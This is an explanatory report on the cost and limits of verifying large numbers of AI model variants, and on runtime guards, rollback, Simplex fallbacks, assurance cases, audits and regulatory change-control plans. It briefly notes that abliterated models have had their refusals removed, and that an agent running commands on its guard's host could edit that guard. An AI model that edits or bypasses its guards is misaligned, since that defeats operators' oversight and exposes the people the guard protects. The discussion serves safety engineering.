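Between 180 and 210 new Qwen variants appeared each day during the first seven months of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in its account of *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), puts the total at more than 170,000 by the end of November. It also reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (folders that hold a model, a dataset or an app) on Hugging Face in September. The number of variants may therefore soon depend less on how many people want to make one.

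*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Some variants are made only to work with a particular piece of software. Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026), as quoted by the Japanese news site らぼまる, presents separate adapters of the same Qwen model for three agent tools, which are programs that let a model run commands and edit files. With one of these tools, the adapter raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, from 39% to 55%. A gain like that gives a developer who supports ten tools a good reason to make a variant for each one.

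These counts cover only published files and leave out the private copies that companies host for their customers. They also don't show how many adapters one system serves. One running copy of a base model can apply a different adapter to each request, and storage hardly limits the number of adapters. If each adapter takes 100 megabytes, a 10-terabyte disk holds 100,000.

### A budget for checking them all

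Suppose an operator has 1 million variants and wants to prove 100 properties of each. Each property has to hold in 1,000 separate regions of inputs, and each proof takes 10 seconds on one processor. The total is

1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000 × 10 seconds = 10¹² seconds,

or about 31,700 processor-years, where a processor-year is one processor working for a year. The table applies the same assumptions to other numbers of variants, with an assumed price of 5 cents per processor-hour.

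| What the operator verifies | Variants | Processor-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0.03 | $14 |
| The Qwen variants | 170,000 | 5,400 | $2.4 million |
| The illustrative million | 1 million | 31,700 | $14 million |
| Every model on Hugging Face | 3.2 million | 101,000 | $44 million |
| Every on-off combination of 40 adapters | 1.1 trillion | 35 billion | $15 trillion |

A large company could pay any of these sums except the one in the last row. Doubling the number of variants doubles the cost, so the number alone doesn't make verification unaffordable. However, these sums assume 10 seconds, which is unrealistic.

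That figure fits a very small network. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues, 2026) reports average times of 331 to 634 seconds for 50 properties of digit classifiers with 64 hidden units, or roughly 7 to 13 seconds per property. Such a classifier has about 51,000 weights, while the Qwen model with the three agent adapters has 27 billion. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, one proof for that model would take about 61 days, and the illustrative million would take 17 billion processor-years. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the bounds for such a deep network would probably be too loose to prove anything.

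The time needed for a single proof can also grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. Each one can double the number of cases, so ten more can turn a 10-second proof into one that takes almost three hours, and twenty more into one that takes about 121 days. A few hard proofs can then take up most of the computing time. If one proof in 10,000 took 121 days and the rest took 10 seconds each, the hard proofs would need about 100 times as much computation as all the others together.

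A time limit on each proof caps the total computing time but can leave some proofs unfinished. With 100,000 proofs for each of the million variants and a limit of 100 seconds per proof, the total can't exceed 317,000 processor-years. But if one proof in 100,000 ran out of time, at random, about 63% of the variants would have at least one unfinished proof.

When adapters can be combined freely, each one doubles the number of variants, so 40 adapters produce 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The easiest way to reduce the work is to restrict the combinations. If customers may use at most two adapters at once, only 821 variants remain, and with at most three there are 10,701. An operator could also wait until a customer requests a combination before verifying it, since a service with a million requests a day can't use more than a million combinations a day. But customers would then have to wait for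 the proofs, and proofs for a million combinations would take 11.6 days on one processor.

### Certificates that arrive too late

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that verification takes substantial resources, but note that it only has to be done once unless the model changes. A model that changes every few hours would need repeated verification.

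Suppose a model gets a new checkpoint every five hours, as Composer does, and a proof takes 12 hours. A verifier that starts on a checkpoint at hour 0 finishes at hour 12, after newer checkpoints have come out at hours 5 and 10. It then starts on the hour-10 checkpoint and finishes at hour 24, after two more releases, so every certificate describes a model that users no longer have.

Proving several checkpoints in parallel doesn't shorten the delay, because each certificate still arrives 12 hours after its checkpoint is released. The operator has to either split each proof among many processors or hold back each checkpoint until its proof is ready. Holding checkpoints back keeps the certificate current, but customers always get a model that is at least 12 hours old.

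In the illustrative budget, the 100,000 proofs for one variant don't depend on each other, so the work is easy to divide. About 56 processors could finish them within five hours. Keeping up with 180 to 210 new Qwen variants a day would take roughly 2,100 to 2,400 processors. If all million variants changed every five hours, the operator would need about 56 million processors.

Ordinary software testing faces the same time limit. *Transformers Model Integration Contracts* (Ziadé, 2026) describes the tests for Transformers, a Hugging Face code library that supports more than 750 types of model. The library has over 88,000 tests for ordinary processors and over 200,000 daily tests for graphics cards. Running all of them on every proposed change would be impractical, so each change gets a selection. On 30 July 2026, a change meant for one type of model, T5, also affected a related type, UMT5,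 and gave it access during training to the tokens it was supposed to predict. Nothing crashed, and the bug stayed in the main code for almost two months.

The engineers later replayed the changes with a small UMT5 model on an ordinary processor, and this test detected the bug every time. A test that small can run on every change. It also covers every variant that uses the same code, so the compute it needs doesn't depend on the number of variants.

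### Why a shared region saves more than a faster proof

Let N be the number of variants and c the time to verify one of them completely. If reusing old proofs makes verification s times faster, the total is

N·c / s.

With IVAN's average speed-up of 2.4, the 31,700 processor-years fall to about 13,200. But the total is still proportional to N, so it returns to 31,700 once there are 2.4 times as many variants. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, says the site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models in seven months. At that rate, the number of models would grow 2.4-fold in a little over two and a half years. The templates that Das and colleagues studied have the same limitation.

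With a shared safe region, the total is

R + N·m + (1 − q)·N·c,

where R is the time to prove the region, m is the time to check whether a variant lies inside it, and q is the share of variants that do. The last term is for variants outside the region, which still need their own proofs.

For the digit classifier with 51,000 weights, the membership check takes about 100,000 comparisons, two for each weight. A processor that does a billion comparisons a second could check a million variants in under two minutes, plus the time to read the files. If the proof for the region takes 100 times as long as the proofs for a single variant, and every variant lies in the region, the total for a million variants falls from 31,700 processor-years to about 3.2. Each extra variant then adds a fraction of a millisecond instead of 11.6 days.

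The total processor time depends heavily on q, the fraction of variants that fall inside the region. If 1% fall outside, their proofs take 317 processor-years, about 100 times as long as everything else. If half fall outside, their proofs take 15,800 processor-years. Even if the region proof and membership checks took no time, the total would shrink by at most a factor of 1/(1 − q), so a thousandfold reduction requires at least 99.9% of variants to fall inside the region.

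### When variants cannot share a proof

Two safe variants may be too far apart for one region. Take a network with two weights in a row,

y = v·ReLU(u·x),

with x from 0 to 1 and the usual property that y ≤ 1.7. One variant has u = 4 and v = 0.4, and the other has u = 0.4 and v = 4. Both reach at most 1.6, so both are safe. But any box that contains both also contains u = 4 and v = 4, which gives an output of 16. No verifier can certify such a box, because the property is false inside it.

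The operator can give each variant its own region, or sort a large collection into groups of similar variants, with one region per group. At 3.2 processor-years per region, 1,000 groups would take about 3,200 processor-years, a tenth of the original budget. Grouping works best for variants of one base model because they start from the same weights. Models with different numbers of layers can't share a region.

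Some variants have to stay outside the region because their makers set out to break the property it guarantees. For example, a region that guaranteed refusals could not contain a model altered to stop refusing. Of the 30 models at the top of Hugging Face's trending list in late October, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, which are common labels for copies with their safety limits removed. Two of the four were listed with more than 1.7 million downloads each.

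Proofs for two adapters don't prove their combination either. In the example network from the last section,

y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(1 − x),

the output never exceeds the larger of a and b, and both start at 1. One adapter adds 0.5 to a, which gives a maximum of 1.5. Another adds 0.4, which gives 1.4. Each adapter is safe alone, but together they raise a to 1.9 and break the limit of 1.7.

An operator can prevent this by dividing the allowed change among the adapters in advance. The property allows each weight to rise by 0.7, so any two adapters are safe together if each changes a weight by at most 0.35. For all 40 to be safe together, each can change a weight by at most 0.0175. An adapter limited to such small changes may be too weak to be useful.

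Averaging the weights of two safe variants can also produce an unsafe one. If one variant has weights 4 and 0.4 and the other has 0.4 and 4, both averaged weights are 2.2, and the output reaches 4.84. Mohammadi and colleagues address this problem in federated learning, where several clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the weights. They give each weight a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The certificate guarantees a minimum probability that a model drawn from these distributions has the property.

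Each client finds up to eight separate boxes of weights and calculates the probability that its model falls in each. The server then takes one box from every client, averages their limits and verifies the averaged box. It counts the probability of that combination only if the averaged box passes. The clients' own certificates are not enough, because averaging safe models can produce an unsafe one.

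The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of clients. With eight boxes per client, two clients give 64 combinations, three give 512, five give 32,768 and ten would give over a billion. The experiment allowed 20,000 combinations for each property, which five clients already exceed.

On classifiers of digits and clothing, this method guaranteed average safety probabilities of 23% to 47%. When the server ignored the clients' boxes and searched for safe boxes directly around the averaged model, it guaranteed 73% to 91%. The gap widened as more clients joined. Direct verification therefore seems better for an operator who has the averaged model. The weight distributions in these tests were very narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.00001 for every weight, and wider ones would probably be harder to certify.

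### False alarms across a million monitors

A monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms works well for one model, but across a million healthy variants that limit allows up to 50,000 false alarms. If another 100 variants were faulty and the monitors caught them all, only about one alarm in 500 could be true.

The simplest correction divides the 5% among the variants, so each monitor's false-alarm probability can be at most 0.000005%. The probability of any false alarm across the whole collection is then at most 5%, even if the variants' errors are related. For an anytime-valid test, the betting score M must then reach 20 million instead of 20.

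Because M grows by multiplication, the time to detection grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0 and that of 20 million is about 16.8, so the monitor needs roughly 5.6 times as much evidence. In the example of the agent in the windy row, detection would take about 376 steps to the right instead of 67. Doubling the number of variants would add only about 15 more steps. The computing time for monitoring, however, grows in proportion to the number of variants.

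A delay of 5.6 times can still matter if a fault does harm from the start. An operator who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to limit their share among all alarms. With a million monitors, the operator can flag k variants at a chosen moment if the score of each has reached

1,000,000 / (0.05·k).

On average, at most 5% of the flagged variants will then be healthy. If 1,000 variants are suspicious, the threshold is 20,000, which takes about 221 steps to reach in the windy row. The lower threshold helps when many variants fail at about the same time, but for a single faulty variant the threshold is again 20 million.

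A fault that many variants share can be easier to find than a fault in only one. Suppose a change to the base model affects 67 variants in the same way and their observations are independent. If the operator multiplies the variants' scores, one step from each gives about as much evidence as 67 steps from a single variant. The combined alarm indicates that the base model needs checking, but it doesn't identify the affected variants.

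### How far the infeasibility argument goes

Verifying every variant is possible for networks with tens of thousands of weights, where the illustrative budget comes to about $14 per variant. For large language models, it is impossible in practice today, mostly because nobody can prove that even one variant refuses dangerous requests. That problem doesn't depend on the number of variants.

The theoretical results are weaker support than they may appear. NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances, and verifiers solve many large instances quickly. Undecidability results, such as Rice's theorem, are about programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every such program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. But a network with fixed weights does a fixed amount of arithmetic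 for each input, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. Testing every input would settle any property of the network's outputs, although it could take longer than the age of the universe.

An AI agent that runs indefinitely and stores notes in external memory is closer to an unrestricted program. If the operator limits its steps and its memory, the question becomes decidable again, though answering it may still take a long time.

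No theorem rules out efficient proofs for a well-structured family of models. For example, the tiny network with output weights a and b has infinitely many variants, but the property holds exactly when neither weight exceeds 1.7, so two comparisons are enough to check any variant. Each variant still requires some work, because an attacker could tamper with any file that isn't read. But reading a file and comparing its weights with stored limits takes very little computation.

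It is an open question whether a useful language model can have this kind of structure. Results from certified training are discouraging so far, since it made image classifiers much easier to verify but also much less accurate. These results are experimental, and better methods could change them.

### Ways to avoid checking every variant

**Risk tiers** put the most thorough checks where a failure would do the most harm. According to 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads. Under the illustrative assumptions, verifying the top 1.5%, or about 44,000 models, would take 1,400 processor-years and cost roughly $620,000.

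Download counts are a poor measure of risk, however, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, and a model that controls a chemical plant may have only one user. Tiers based on use and on the actions a model can take would make more sense. An operator that runs the models itself usually has the information needed to assign these tiers, but a website that only distributes the files doesn't.

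**Sampling** works if the operator only needs to know how common failures are. If 3,000 variants chosen at random all pass, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the whole collection would fail. On the illustrative assumptions, this takes 95 processor-years, compared with 31,700 to check all million variants. But up to about 1,000 variants could still fail, and the sample doesn't identify them. If only one variant were bad, the operator would have to check 950,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore suits a regulator who wants to know whether a company's process is sound, but not a customer who needs a certificate for their own variant.

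**Limiting the permitted changes** does cover each variant. A company that hosts its customers' adapters can accept those inside a safe region, send the rest for individual verification, and forbid unchecked combinations. Customers lose some flexibility as a result. In the digit experiments with safe regions, the certified boxes often left too little room to learn a second task well. This approach also needs an operator who can refuse updates, and nobody can do that for a model whose weights are public.

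**A shared guard** covers every variant without needing a proof or a membership check for each one. The guard is a small program between the model and the outside world, and the operator verifies the guard instead of the models. In the example network, the guard could replace y with

min(y, 1.7).

The property now holds for every a and b, including variants that don't exist yet and all combinations of adapters. One proof is enough, provided that every output passes through the guard.

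A guard can enforce only rules whose violations it can detect, such as a limit on a payment or a ban on deleting certain files. For those actions, it clearly gives the most assurance for the effort. It can't guarantee that medical advice is correct, and it doesn't repair the underlying model. With the guard in place, a broken variant that always produced 5 would always produce 1.7, which satisfies the property but is no more useful.

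## What happens when a check fails or an approval expires

When a check fails, the guard that replaced y with min(y, 1.7) changes one output. An operator can also hand control to a simpler system, restore the previous weights or stop the system. The choice depends on how soon the failure will do harm and on what the system can safely fall back to.

| Response | What the operator needs beforehand | Time it takes | What can still be wrong afterwards |
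|---|---|---|---|
| Block or replace one action | A rule that recognises the bad action | Has to finish before the action takes effect | The model keeps proposing bad actions |
| Switch to a simpler system | A fallback that works from the current state | Hundredths of a second in some robots | The service is less capable |
| Restore the previous weights | A stored copy of the weights, adapters, memory and settings | Seconds or minutes, once somebody has noticed the problem | Earlier harm remains |
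| Stop | A state in which stopping is safe | An instant for a chatbot, hours for a chemical plant | There is no service |

One system can use several of these. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) design a controller for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. If radiation passes a first threshold, the controller slows the robot. If it passes a second, the robot halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both modes the controller ignores operators' commands, so nobody can override it by mistake. Halting is safe for a robot on wheels but not for a flying drone, which would fall if it stopped its motors.

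### Restoring the previous weights

Loading old weights takes much less time than finding out they are needed. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and a disk that reads 3 gigabytes a second can read it in 18 seconds. Suppose an update makes one answer in 10,000 harmful on a service with a million requests a day. If the alarm comes after six hours and restoring the old weights takes ten minutes, users receive about 25 harmful answers before the alarm and fewer than one during the restoration.

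Restoring the weights doesn't retract those 25 answers. If the model was an agent, restoring them doesn't reverse a payment or make a leaked password secret again either. The faulty version may also have written notes into a memory that the restored version will read. A company that retrains on users' reactions, as Cursor does, has to discard the reactions to the faulty version, or it will train the next update on them.

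In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how well rollback works for a simulated two-armed robot that learns to put a peg in a hole. They did four runs of 13 training rounds each. In three rounds of each run, they replaced the newly trained version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its weights, making 12 damaged versions in total.

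In one robot experiment, a rollback rule restored the previous version whenever the robot's reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The rule caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and never fired without cause. The three it missed were all in one run, where the drops stayed within 15%. But rollback achieved very little. In the rounds with damaged versions, the robot lost an average of 17.6% of its reward, about as much as with no protection (14.5%). Recovery took about one round with or without rollback, because ordinary training usually repaired the damage.

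Testing before release worked better. A gate ran 30 fresh trials of each new version and 30 of the current one, and released the new version only if its average reward was at most 10% lower. The gate rejected all 12 damaged versions, but this was almost certain in advance because each had lost at least 16%. It also rejected an average of 22.5% of the undamaged versions, some of which may really have been worse. Qin and colleagues conclude that the gate should come first, with rollback as a backup.

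A rollback can also be incomplete. In the same experiment, the program restored the old weights but not the record of each module's best earlier score, so that record could still refer to the discarded version. An operator who uses activation monitors must also restore the monitors that match the old weights. Even after a complete rollback, the old version may perform worse than it did before, because the environment may have changed since it was trained.

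### The Simplex design

Engineers first used the Simplex design to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a capable controller that nobody trusts, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. With a neural network as the capable controller, one common version works like this:

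1. The network proposes an action.
2. A decision rule predicts where the action would lead and tests whether the fallback could still reach a safe state from there.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over.
4. Once the system is well inside its safe range again, the network regains control.

For example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall 14 metres away. Its brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second, so from speed v it can stop within v²/10 metres, or 10 metres at its present speed. The rule checks a new proposal every 0.2 seconds.

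If the network proposes to hold the speed, the car will be 12 metres from the wall at the next check and will need 10 metres to stop, so the rule allows this. If the network proposes to accelerate by 5 metres per second squared, the car will be 11.9 metres from the wall at 11 metres per second and will need 12.1 metres to stop. The rule rejects this, and the fallback brakes the car to a halt 4 metres before the wall. Accelerating for those 0.2 seconds would have made a later collision unavoidable.

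Suppose the car can stop in time now. It will still be able to after braking or after any action that the rule accepts, so it can always stop in time, whatever the network proposes. This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after any update to them, and one guard can serve any number of variants.

The proof depends on the brakes, so a change in the road surface can invalidate the certificate even though a change to the model cannot. If ice halves the braking force, the car needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. The rule would still let it get as close as 14 metres to the wall at that speed, and it would then hit the wall at about 5.5 metres per second even with the brakes fully on.

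For more complicated machines, engineers must calculate the set of states from which the fallback can recover. Nesti and colleagues describe two methods. One uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that falls as the fallback brings the system under control, to find a region from which recovery is guaranteed. The other, reachability analysis, calculates all the states the system might enter next, which can take too much computation for a small onboard computer.

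A cautious rule may switch to the fallback so often that the neural network rarely controls the system. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that its rule avoided this in a simulated microgrid (a small local power grid), switching only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

Some good fallbacks are themselves too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

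A correct guard can still fail if it acts too late or if a fault corrupts it. In *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, De Niz (2020) points out that a correct command at the wrong moment can crash a drone, and proposes a protected timer that triggers a safe action if the untrusted software misses its deadline. Nesti and colleagues run the network and the guard in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that an attacker who takes over the network's software cannot reach the guard.

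The fallback must also be ready when the guard switches to it. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) compute a new fallback policy in about 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. They run this calculation continuously alongside the learning controller, because a robot could lose its balance while waiting for the result.

In the traditional design, the fallback stayed in control permanently after taking over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the network and to retrain it on the situations it had handled badly. Returning control too early can make the system unstable, as the two controllers keep replacing each other. A common precaution is to require a larger safety margin for the return than for the takeover.

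### A robot that keeps learning behind a guard

In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) used such a guard with a controller that never stops learning and tested it on four-legged robots. The safety limits define a region of permitted states, and the fallback takes over at the edge of a smaller region inside it. If a robot's height may vary by 12 centimetres either way and the inner region is 60% as wide, the fallback takes over when the height has varied by 7.2 centimetres. The remaining 4.8 centimetres allow for delays in the sensors, the calculation and the motors.

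The fallback uses a simple physical model of the robot, which it updates from the latest sensor readings each time it takes over. It then applies the rule

a = F·(s − s\*),

where a is the action, s is the robot's current state and s\* is a target state inside the inner region. F is a matrix of numbers that the program calculates so that the robot stays within its limits on the way to the target. The learning controller also trains on what the fallback did. The closer the robot is to its limits, the more of the training examples come from the fallback.

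In the main comparison, simulated robots had to cross uneven ground with icy patches and pass four waypoints. Each method had 4,500 episodes of training first.

| Method | Outcome | Waypoints | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL (safety built into the reward) | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL (learning combined with a physical model) | Collided | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance (an earlier guarded design) | Fell | 2 | – | – |
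| Neural Simplex | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| The new fallback alone | Succeeded | 4 | 55.5 s | 26,818 J |
| Real-DRL | Succeeded | 4 | 45.3 s | 21,742 J |

With learning, the guarded robot took 18% less time and used 19% less energy than the fallback alone. The two older guarded designs failed. Mao and colleagues argue that such designs depend on the fallback already being safe, and that this condition fails when the fallback's physical model no longer matches the ground. Their own guarantee has a weaker form of the same condition, because it holds only if the mismatch between model and reality stays below a known bound. If the mismatch grows too large, a further mechanism estimates it and is meant to compensate.

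The learning controller trained on a real robot for 20 episodes of 15 seconds each. The experimenters then switched off the fallback, and the robot still walked safely. With the guard on, it also withstood kicks, pushes and a sudden load of about 4 pounds on its back. The demonstrations are encouraging, but the comparison gives only one result per method, so it doesn't establish how often the guard would fail.

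### A guard that only stops the system

Qin and colleagues also built a guard for their robots. They report that it reduced safety violations by 98–100% on five of six simulated tasks, but it did so by discarding the robot's whole action on most steps, and the robots completed none of the six tasks.

The cause was a forbidden zone the researchers had placed over the middle of the workspace, where the arm had to move. Because of a second bug, the guard always used the centre of that zone as the arm's position. The test measured violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task, so every number looked good. After the researchers fixed the second bug, the guard still blocked 75% to 100% of steps, depending on the task.

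They recommend two simple checks: running a movement known to be good to confirm that the guard allows it, and confirming that the guard receives the robot's real position. An operator should also report task success alongside violations.

### Rules for language-model agents

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, recommends the Simplex design for vehicles, drones and robots that contain large general-purpose models. The model may propose any action, but it has the authority to act only while the conditions in the safety argument hold. The guard rejects or alters a single action after a small violation, and the fallback takes over if the assumptions behind the argument fail. The agenda treats verification of unrestricted general-purpose models as a distant goal and argues that safe deployment should not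 have to wait for it.

Zheng and colleagues write about physical systems, but part of the approach carries over to language-model agents, which act through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, such as a payment with an amount and an account number, so an ordinary program can check it. Suppose an agent may spend at most €1,000 a day. The guard keeps a running total and accepts a payment only if

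total so far + new payment ≤ 1,000.

An engineer can prove that this rule enforces the limit if every payment goes through the guard. The guard has to track the running total, because a guard that only limited each payment to €100 would let the agent make 50 payments of €99, or €4,950 in all.

For agents, a rough counterpart to testing whether a safe state stays reachable is testing whether somebody can undo the action. A guard can turn every deletion into a move to a folder that keeps files for 30 days, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. It can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo. Most office tasks can wait a few seconds for a check, which makes agents easier to guard in this respect than robots, which could fall in that time.

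Isolation matters at least as much for a software agent as for a robot, because an agent that can run commands on the machine that hosts its guard may be able to edit the guard. The guard therefore needs its own machine or account, and the agent should not hold the bank password.

Tool calls are harder to check when they contain programs. If a rule lets an agent run any Python script, a permitted call can do almost anything. The operator can instead run scripts in a closed environment and limit which files and network addresses they can reach. This firmly limits where a script can do damage but doesn't ensure that its result is right.

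Free text is the hardest case. The guard has an easy fallback, a fixed refusal that someone has read and approved, but it lacks a decision rule for when to send it. The car's rule relies on a formula for stopping distance, but no formula predicts what a reader will do with a paragraph about chemistry. A second model can judge the text, but it makes errors, so there is no longer a proof that the guard works. The second model may also change, so it needs the same checks as the first. Even the refusal isn't always safe, for example when a user asks what to do about an overdose.

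Many rules that look formal also depend on an earlier judgement. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a street. A plan based on that description can be logically correct and still fail to account for the pedestrian. Similarly, a rule against sending customer data outside a company works only if a program has correctly labelled the data.

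### Keeping an assurance case current

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Traditionally, it is a document that people write and update by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that found this upkeep expensive and error-prone. The research also found that analyses of a change tend to be too pessimistic, so engineers redo work that the change has not affected.

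To keep a case current, the operator needs to record what each piece of evidence applies to and what would make it invalid. Suppose a company fine-tunes the model inside its payment agent. Three claims in the case might then fare as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Conditions | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never spends more than €1,000 a day | A proof about the guard | The guard's code is the same, and all payments go through it | Still valid |
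| The model refuses at least 99% of dangerous requests | A test | The weights, adapters and system prompt match the tested version, and requests resemble those in the test | Withdrawn |
| The activation monitor catches 90% of harmful requests | A measurement | The activations come from the same model | Withdrawn |

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI conference, 2026) describes a framework that puts such claims in a form a program can process. Each claim consists of the property's name, a description, the way of measuring it, the measured value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a hash of the tested file and a link to the test log, and the context lists details such as the dataset and the software version. An automatic gate compares the claims with a written policy before each deployment. In a case study on a system that looks up documents before answering,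 the gate blocked versions that broke the policy.

Zhao also proposes rules for what happens to a claim when someone turns one component into another. For example, the claim that a dataset contains no personal information is either true or false. After a model is trained on that dataset, the framework replaces the claim with a measurement of how well the model resists attempts to find out what was in its training data.

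The rules for combining components need more care, because a program can apply them automatically even when they are invalid. If two image classifiers with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score as a conservative estimate. But if each score is the share of images that the classifier gets right under attack, both may be right on only 40% of the images. The pair would then score 0.4 if it settled every disagreement in favour of the wrong answer.

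Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework, developed at the University of Manchester, covers three phases:

- **Design.** Engineers verify formal models of the system, and software turns some of the results into an assurance case. When those results change, the software rewrites the affected parts of the argument.
- **Operation.** Monitors watch the assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption fails, or if confidence in a claim drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim.
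- **Change.** After an update, an analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers renew the evidence for the last two groups, in an order that depends on cost and on how critical each claim is to safety. Each renewed claim gets a new version number.

Only the design phase has been built so far, and engineers still have to link the results of one of its two verification tools by hand. The other two phases, which matter most for a model that changes after deployment, are still only planned.

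Zheng and colleagues add a way to avoid withdrawing too much. If an engineer can show that an updated component still meets the guarantees on which the rest of the system relies, they need to renew only the evidence about that component. This works well for the payment guard but less well for a language model, because nobody can precisely check a guarantee such as "gives sensible answers".

Withdrawing a claim should affect what the system is allowed to do. Otherwise, the new case only describes an unsafe system more accurately. An operator can tie each permission to the claims that support it. For instance, if the refusal test expires, the agent could lose access to laboratory equipment but still schedule meetings. But if new versions came out faster than the test could run, the agent would never regain that access.

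In their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) warn that an outside audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and each finding to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Auditors would closely examine slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, at regular intervals and carry out extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would cover what changes quickly, such as API behaviour.

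Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. The second involves more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's own statements, and they propose it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level.

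A finding can be withdrawn automatically and on time only if the auditor learns that the model has changed, and at the lower levels that information comes largely from the company. Proofs of inference and secure hardware could eventually provide it independently, but they are not yet ready at the scale of a large commercial service.

### Approving updates in advance

If every update needed a new approval, frequent retraining would be impossible in regulated industries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which specifies future updates to a device's AI software. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the FDA issued the first version of its guidance on 4 December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control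 Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025.

A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews it with the device application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make each covered update without a new application, while some other changes still require one.

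A plan might allow a company to retrain a skin-cancer detector on images from new cameras, as long as the detector still finds at least 95% of the cancers in a fixed test. The company could release a version that finds 96% to hospitals straight away, but not one that finds 93%. It would have to apply again if it wanted the software to diagnose a different disease.

The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. The provider must assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical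 documentation.

Article 72 of the Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

Under the Act's original text, most of these rules apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027 at the latest, so providers need to check which timetable is in force.

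The main difference is who examines the plan. FDA staff review it before authorising the device, whereas under the EU Act the providers of most listed high-risk systems, including recruitment software, do the assessment themselves. The FDA review gives patients more assurance that someone independent has looked at the plan, but it applies only to medical devices.

Both approaches require the provider to specify changes before they happen. That is realistic for a detector with one task and an agreed test, and a safe region could serve as evidence. For a general assistant that learns from whatever its users bring up, a provider could describe the training procedure in advance but not what the model will learn. Approval would then depend almost entirely on the test each new version has to pass, and for language models that test still can't show that harmful behaviour is absent.
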